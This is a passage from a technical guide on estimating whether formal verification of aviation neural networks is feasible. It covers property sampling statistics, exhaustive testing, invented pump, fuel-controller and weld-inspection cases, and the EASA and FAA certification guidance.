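The sample size doesn't depend on N, so 3,000 queries support the same percentage for a billion properties as for a million. Tightening that percentage by another factor of ten takes ten times as many queries.

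Proving a sample of the properties doesn't prove the rest. If an engineer proves 3,000 properties out of a million, up to 1,000 of the others may be false, and the engineer won't know which. That may be acceptable for a maintenance estimate if a rare error only leads to an early inspection. It isn't acceptable if the requirement allows no violations, or if an attacker could search for the cases that fail.

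Properties that the verifier can't resolve count as failures. If it proves 2,940 of 3,000 randomly chosen properties and times out on 60, the engineer can claim only that fewer than about 2.5% of all properties are false or too hard for the verifier to resolve. Leaving out the timeouts and dividing 3 by 2,940 would lower the bound to 0.1%, but this assumes that hard properties are true as often as easy ones. Replacing each timeout with another random property has the same effect as leaving it out.

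A sample with a few failures is still useful, but it supports a weaker claim. The limit rises from 3/n with no failures to about 4.7/n with one, 6.3/n with two and 10.5/n with five. The engineer must fix the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps adding properties until the result looks good will eventually get a misleading result. An engineer who uses the failures to retrain the network also needs a new sample, because the retrained network may have learned to handle the old sample.

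A result from a sample of properties applies only to the set the sample came from. If an engineer draws 3,000 points from ten recorded flights, the result describes the points in those flights and is weak evidence about other flights, however many points the sample contains. Likewise, if properties fail in 0.1% of grid cells, the system may fail more or less than 0.1% of the time, because it may spend most of its time in a few cells. To estimate how much of the time the system fails, the engineer has to sample properties in proportion to how often their conditions occur.

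The sample by Irfan and colleagues contains about 808 boxes per network. Even if none of them failed, the sample could only establish that no more than about 0.4% of a single network's boxes fail. Pooling all 45 networks would give a tighter limit, but it could hide a bad network like the one that gave the expected advisory in only 67% of the volume checked.

### Restricting the claim to critical regions

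Some properties matter much more than others. If a collision-avoidance requirement concerns only intruders in the nearest quarter of the range and half of the possible headings, the earlier grid of 3.2 million cells shrinks to 400,000.

The proofs then cover only those cells. The system also needs a check that reliably detects when an input leaves the verified region, and another safeguard, such as the original table, to handle those inputs. Engineers should choose the critical regions from a hazard analysis before they see any results, because dropping a region whose properties failed changes the requirement.

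### Testing every possible input

Quantising the inputs, as described earlier, may let the engineer run the network on every combination of input values it could receive. If each of n inputs can take q values, there are qⁿ combinations. The next table is based on a rate of one million combinations per second, which a GPU may reach with a small network and large batches.

| Inputs | 20 values each | 100 values each | 256 values each |
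|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 seconds | 2.8 hours | 13 days |
| 6 | 64 seconds | 12 days | 9 years |
| 7 | 21 minutes | 3 years | 2,300 years |
| 10 | 119 days | 3 million years | 38 billion years |

Exhaustive testing is therefore practical for five or six coarsely rounded inputs, but infeasible for ten inputs with 100 values each. When practical, it gives very strong evidence. If engineers run the tests with the deployed software and hardware, the results include any arithmetic rounding errors and don't depend on a verifier being correct. The final system must also round its inputs the same way, because the tests don't cover the values in between.

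Rounding can also make the inputs too coarse. In the networks that Irfan and colleagues studied, the intruder's position ahead of or behind the aircraft ranges from −36,656 to 36,656 feet. Dividing that range into 100 equal steps makes each one 733 feet wide, but a near collision means a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet. The steps would have to be narrower near the aircraft and wider further away.

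Proving a property for a whole region is faster than testing every possible input in it if the region contains enough inputs. At a million tests per second, a 7-millisecond proof takes less time than testing if its region contains more than 7,000 possible inputs, or about six values for each of five input variables. A 226-second proof has to cover more than 226 million, or about 47 values for each variable.

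*Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) compares exhaustive testing with model checking, a formal method that explores the possible states of a system. The network had 141 parameters and classified types of leukaemia from five genetic features. Testing every noise combination was faster, but its time and memory use grew more quickly as the allowed noise increased. If noise changes each of the five inputs by a whole percentage, there are 4.1 million combinations for changes of up to 10% in either direction and 116 million for up to 20%. Naseer and colleagues stored all the combinations before starting, but a program can avoid the memory problem by generating them in small groups.

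Exhaustive testing can also replace local proofs if few inputs vary at a time. Suppose that each of the 20 sensors in the earlier example has 256 possible values. For 1,000 data points, testing every error in any one sensor takes 5.1 million runs, or about five seconds. Testing errors in any two sensors takes 3.5 hours, so neither requirement needs a verifier, but testing any three would take 221 days. Testing every change to any three pixels in a single 28 by 28 image, with 256 values per pixel, would take more than 42 years, while FocusBranch proved most such properties in seconds.

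## Deciding whether formal verification is applicable

Depending on the number of properties, the results of the pilot run and the budget, a team can verify all the properties, verify some and rely on other evidence for the rest, or do without formal verification.

### The procedure

1. Write down the claim the project needs, the inputs it covers and the share of properties that may remain unproved.
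2. Count the properties in the form the verifier accepts, and calculate the mean time the project can afford for each.
3. Run a pilot on a random sample.
4. Compute the total time and cost, with timeouts at their full limit and repeated runs included.
5. If the total is too high, apply the reductions that keep the claim intact. Consider weakening the claim only after that.
6. Count, sample and compute again for the reduced set.
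7. Choose full verification, partial verification or none.

The claim comes first because it determines how many proofs the project needs and how much harm an unresolved property does:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Effect of an unresolved property |
|---|---|---|
| The output stays within its limits for every input in the operating range | Proofs for a grid that covers the range | Leaves a gap that needs a safeguard |
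| The output stays within its limits around each recorded data point | A proof for every point | Removes that point from the claim |
| Fewer than 0.1% of the properties are false | Proofs for about 3,000 random properties | Counts as a failure |
| The engineers searched for faults and corrected those they found | A search for counterexamples | None |

Some requirements fail at this step because nobody can write them as properties. For example, "Recognise the runway in fog" doesn't define which pixel values count as fog. Cofer cites requirements and network size as reasons why perception networks are the hardest to verify.

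The second step can also end the process early. With 64 workers and five days, as in the earlier example, a grid of 10 billion cells leaves about 2 milliseconds per cell. If the fastest available check takes 7 milliseconds, the engineer can reject that grid without a pilot run.

In the fifth step, the engineer should try staged checking, larger regions and covering designs before random sampling or a narrower operating range. A reduction changes the queries as well as their number, so the engineer has to repeat the pilot run afterwards.

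A pilot run can show that full verification is infeasible, but it can't guarantee success, because some properties in the full set may time out even if none in the sample do. A team that needs every property proved should therefore decide how to handle a few unresolved ones before starting the full run.

### When to stop

The most important reason to stop is that the share of unresolved queries exceeds what the claim allows and adding machines would not reduce it. The engineer can check whether more computation would help by giving a few of those queries more time.

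Suppose the claim allows 1% of the properties to remain unresolved, but 40 of 200 pilot queries (20%) time out after an hour. The engineer reruns 30 of the 40 with a limit of four hours, which takes at most 120 machine-hours. If none finishes, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of such queries would finish within four hours, so the longer limit would reduce the unresolved share from about 20% to 18% at best. The engineer should then change the verifier, the property or the network, or give up full verification. If 27 of the 30 had finished, the share would have fallen to about 2%, and a limit above four hours would be worth considering.

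A confirmed counterexample is another reason to stop if the claim allows no violations. A full run on the same network would only find more violations, so the engineers should retrain the network and repeat the pilot run before attempting a full run.

The engineers should also stop adaptive splitting if the number of unproved regions keeps growing. They should skip the proofs if they can test every possible input to the network.

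### Three constructed cases

The following cases are invented to show how the procedure works:

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | 500 | 5 million | 1 million |
| Time per property | 4 minutes | 10 ms, plus 4 minutes for 2% of them | about 3 hours |
| Total work | 33 processor-hours | 6,681 processor-hours | 3 million GPU-hours |
| Workers | 16 processors | 64 processors | 1,000 GPUs |
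| Elapsed time | 2.1 hours | 4.3 days | 125 days |
| Decision | Full verification | Full verification with a fallback | No full verification |

The elapsed times assume that the workers are always busy. At 80%, they would be a quarter longer.

### Case A: 500 checks per release

A network estimates the remaining life of a pump. The engineer wants to show that sensor noise can't change the estimate by more than five hours at any of 500 recorded operating points. At four minutes each, the checks take 2,000 processor-minutes, or about two hours on 16 processors.

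A separate pilot run would save little here. The engineer can run the first 50 queries to catch configuration errors and then run the rest. Renting the largest machine in the earlier price table for 33 hours costs about $17, so the team can rerun all the queries for every release.

Suppose the verifier proves 497 properties and times out on three. Running those three overnight on sixteen processors gives them almost 200 processor-hours, far more than the original run used. If they remain unresolved, the engineer has to list them as exceptions.

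If all 500 proofs succeed, the engineer can claim that no noise up to the stated size changes the estimate by more than five hours at any of the 500 recorded operating points. This claim doesn't cover operating points between the recorded ones or imply that the estimates are accurate.

### Case B: five million grid cells

A network with five sensor inputs replaces a lookup table in a fuel controller. The engineer divides three inputs into 20 intervals each and the other two into 25 each, giving 20 × 20 × 20 × 25 × 25 = 5 million cells. In each cell, the network's output must stay within limits taken from the table.

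Computing linear bounds takes 10 milliseconds per cell, so checking every cell takes 14 hours on one processor or 13 minutes on 64. That is fast enough that it makes sense to run this stage in full instead of estimating its result from a sample. It proves 98% of the cells and leaves 100,000 unproved.

The engineer then times a complete verifier on 400 random cells from those 100,000, with a limit of 30 minutes per cell. The mean time is four minutes, including the four runs that timed out. The whole stage would therefore take 6,667 processor-hours, or 4.3 days on 64 processors. If the linear bounds had left 5% of the cells instead of 2%, the stage would have taken almost 11 days.

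Four timeouts in 400 queries suggest that about 1,000 cells will remain unresolved, and the number could plausibly be as high as 2,500. That is at most 0.05% of the grid, so the controller can keep the original table for these cells, as it would for any cells where the verifier finds a counterexample.

With this fallback, the engineer can claim that the controller's output stays within the stated limits for every input in the operating range. The claim depends on the program that switches between the network and the table, so the team has to verify that program by conventional means.

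Without the fallback, the engineer can claim only that the property holds in the proved cells, even if they make up 99.98% of the grid.

### Case C: a million image checks

A network inspects photographs of welds. The requirement covers 10,000 images, each under 100 combinations of lighting and camera position, which makes a million properties. Within each property, the blur and brightness may vary.

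The engineer runs 100 random queries on GPUs, with a limit of four hours per query. The verifier refutes 10 within minutes, proves 30 in about two hours each, and times out on the other 60. At the resulting mean of about three hours per query, checking all one million properties would take 3 million GPU-hours, which is 342 years on one GPU or 125 days on 1,000, and would leave about 600,000 properties unresolved. A similar share of veriFIRE's blur queries went unresolved.

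The engineer reruns 30 of the timeouts with a 16-hour limit, and none finishes. Full verification is therefore impractical for this network even if the company can pay for 1,000 GPUs. The ten counterexamples also show that the network violates the requirement as written.

From the sample, the engineer can make two claims, each with 95% confidence: at least 22% of the million properties are true, and at least 5% are false. Neither figure supports a safety case, but the second is a good reason to retrain the network.

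The engineer can still search the full set for faults by running attacks. At one second each, a million attacks take less than 12 days on one GPU. If the network is retrained, or a change leaves fewer inputs free to vary, the engineer can run another pilot of 100 queries to see whether the decision should change. This takes at most 400 GPU-hours. Until the decision changes, approval of the inspection system has to be based on tests with new photographs and on safeguards such as having a person check doubtful welds.

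### What aviation authorities ask for

An aviation engineer also has to know whether a regulator would accept such evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its guidance on "learning assurance". Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe this in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* as planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements, generalise to new data and be robust.

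The guidance turns this into objectives that require applicants to measure performance on independent data, give a quantified bound on how well the model generalises, and show that converting the trained model for use on the aircraft doesn't degrade its behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal analysis of neural networks as one means of compliance under consideration. If the hardware or software that runs the network changes, the applicant must analyse which objectives to reassess. A feasibility estimate should therefore allow for extra runs after platform changes as well as after retraining.

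Aviation components are graded by the harm their failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) through level D (minor) to level E (no safety effect). EASA will initially accept machine learning only in components at level C or lower. It also gives no credit for making the network a small part of a larger system.

Aviation rules on AI are still changing. EASA published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*), and describes them as a response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). EASA (2026) also invited comments until 12 August on a new issue of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present.

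The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on a means of compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. Collins submitted the network's design, operating conditions, training data, training process and test results.

The FAA expects applicants to define requirements for characteristics such as expected error, level of confidence and sensitivity, and to show that the deployed system meets them. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input is perturbed, and a local-robustness proof bounds that change for the input regions it covers.

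SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aeronautical systems, ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025, their committee aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and a supporting document on use cases is due six months later. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the first version will cover only levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. They add that the FAA is concerned that the draft focuses on the development process instead of evaluating the finished network.

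### The MLEAP findings on formal methods

EASA also commissioned research on how applicants could meet its objectives. In *MLEAP* (2024), Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues compared statistical, formal and empirical methods. In their summary, they rate formal methods as suitable for showing that a trained network is stable, and as the only suitable kind for reachability, meaning which states a system can get into over time. For robustness in rare and extreme situations, they recommend combining formal methods with statistical ones.

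On scalability, the summary describes formal methods as "doable but locally". Most of the properties that current tools can verify concern only inputs near a particular input, though for some networks with few inputs a property can be proved over the whole input space. Galibert and colleagues add that few tools can overcome the scalability problems and that most are still academic. They conclude that combining methods can cover more of the input space while remaining practical.

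The findings are a consortium's, not EASA's official position. One member, Numalis, sells a formal-analysis tool and so has an interest in a favourable assessment of formal methods, which makes the consortium's reservations about scalability more convincing. EASA (2024) said the results would support its rulemaking and its work on the joint standard.

### The runway-alignment study

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a July 2026 report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues study a much more critical system, which they assume is level A. The hypothetical system steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown, using a neural network that estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a camera image. Most of the authors are at GE Aerospace, and the report does not represent FAA policy.

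The network's original developers wanted to analyse it with Marabou, so they gave it only 128 inputs. They cropped each image, converted it to 128 by 256 grey pixels (32,768 in total) and divided it into 128 squares. They then replaced each square with the average of its 16 brightest pixels and shifted all the values so that their mean was 0.5.

A proof about those 128 values can still support a claim about the larger image. If every pixel changes by at most δ, each average of the 16 brightest also changes by at most δ, and the final shift at most doubles that change. Proving the property for changes of up to 2δ in the 128 inputs therefore proves it for changes of up to δ in the 32,768 pixels.

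The number of properties wouldn't be prohibitive either. The test set for the network trained on all light conditions contains 26,396 images. With an upper and a lower limit on each of the two outputs, checking local robustness at one perturbation size takes 105,584 queries. The earlier project, with 64 workers and five days, could spend about 209 seconds on each. The error at night is four to six times as high as in the other light conditions, so a pilot run should sample night images separately.

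Paul and colleagues develop a safety argument whose premises each need evidence, but they don't carry out this verification and leave the choice of tool and procedure to the engineers. Because the network could always give a wrong answer for an unfamiliar image, they add protection outside it. Three cameras each feed a separate network, and the flight management system must announce a failure if all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This check may miss an error that all three networks share, which is more likely if they were trained on the same data.

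### No official number of properties

The MLEAP summary, the runway study, EASA's online summary of NPA 2025-07, and Bezzecchi and colleagues' account of the draft standard give no minimum number of properties or acceptable share of unresolved properties. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, writes that there are currently no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use for EASA's objectives. An applicant should still check the full text of the proposed specifications, and of the standard when it is published.

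In the meantime, engineers have to propose both numbers. They can justify them with the hazard analysis, which shows what happens if an unproved property is false. Discussing the numbers with the authority before the full run is sensible, because all the queries could be useless for certification if the authority requires a different perturbation size or set of data points.

### Simple networks and vision networks

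Cofer groups applications by how critical and how complex they are. For level D functions, he suggests treating the network largely as a black box and testing whether it meets its requirements, with some additional information about its data, architecture and operating conditions. Formal proofs are not essential for these functions.

He considers approval possible up to level A for simple networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs. The developers would have to follow a full learning-assurance process and justify the absence of unintended behaviour, which they could do with formal methods, conventional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense training and test data. He thinks complex networks, including those for vision, cannot yet meet these objectives.

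This division agrees well with the verification times in the constructed cases, with case B among the simple networks and case C among the complex ones. But Cofer's 2023 assessment is more optimistic than current policy. EASA's initial exclusion of levels A and B applies to simple networks too, so a complete set of proofs would not be enough to get a level A network approved.

The runway network doesn't fit neatly into either group because it processes images but has only 128 inputs and four small layers. For a network like this, a pilot run is a better guide to feasibility than the label "vision".

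### Using partial results to improve a network

Cofer's classification concerns what developers need to show before approval. Refaeli and colleagues emphasise a different use of verification in the veriFIRE project, where they used counterexamples and timeouts to guide further work. Verification can therefore be useful early on, even if it never covers all the properties.

The case for counterexamples is strong. One confirmed counterexample reveals a fault, as in the Boeing collision-avoidance network, whatever happens to the other properties.

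Timeouts are much weaker guidance. A query may time out because the network comes close to violating the property or because the verifier's bounds are loose. If many timeouts come from the same operating condition, engineers should test that condition more thoroughly, but the timeouts don't prove that the network is faulty there.

A project whose only goal is to find faults may also not need a complete verifier, since gradient attacks alone found every counterexample in the Airbus study. An engineer should compare the number of extra counterexamples a complete verifier finds in the pilot run with the time it takes to find them.

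Properties used to retrain a network can't also serve as independent evidence for approving it, and the same is true of random samples. Paul and colleagues likewise require separate data for developing and for qualifying a network.

The two views conflict only if someone presents a partial result as proof that a network has no faults. In case C, verification is already useful to the developers, but it can't support approval.

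### A template for the feasibility statement

A feasibility statement should fit on one page and let a reader recalculate the total. This example uses the figures from case B, with workers busy 80% of the time:

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The guarantee, the inputs it covers and any fallback | The controller's output stays within its limits for every input in the operating range. The original table replaces the network in unproved cells. |
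| N | The number of properties and how it was calculated | 20 × 20 × 20 × 25 × 25 = 5 million, with one query per cell |
| Sample | How many properties, how the engineer chose them, and the time limit | Linear bounds on all cells, then 400 random cells from the 100,000 left, with a limit of 30 minutes |
| Mean time | The mean for each stage, with timeouts at their full limit | 10 ms for linear bounds, 4 minutes for the complete verifier |
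| Unresolved share | The share in the sample, its uncertainty, and the largest share the claim allows | 1% of the last stage, plausibly up to 2.5%, or 2,500 cells. The controller has memory for 10,000. |
| Hardware | The type and number of workers, the share of time they are busy, and the elapsed time | 64 processors, busy 80% of the time, 5.4 days per full run |
| Reruns | The number of full runs and of runs on a sample | One full run and three earlier versions tested on 1% of the cells, 5.6 days in total |
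| Residual risk | What could still go wrong if every proof is valid, and what the proofs assume | Sensor values outside the grid, errors in the switch to the table, rounding in the deployed network, faults in the verifier |
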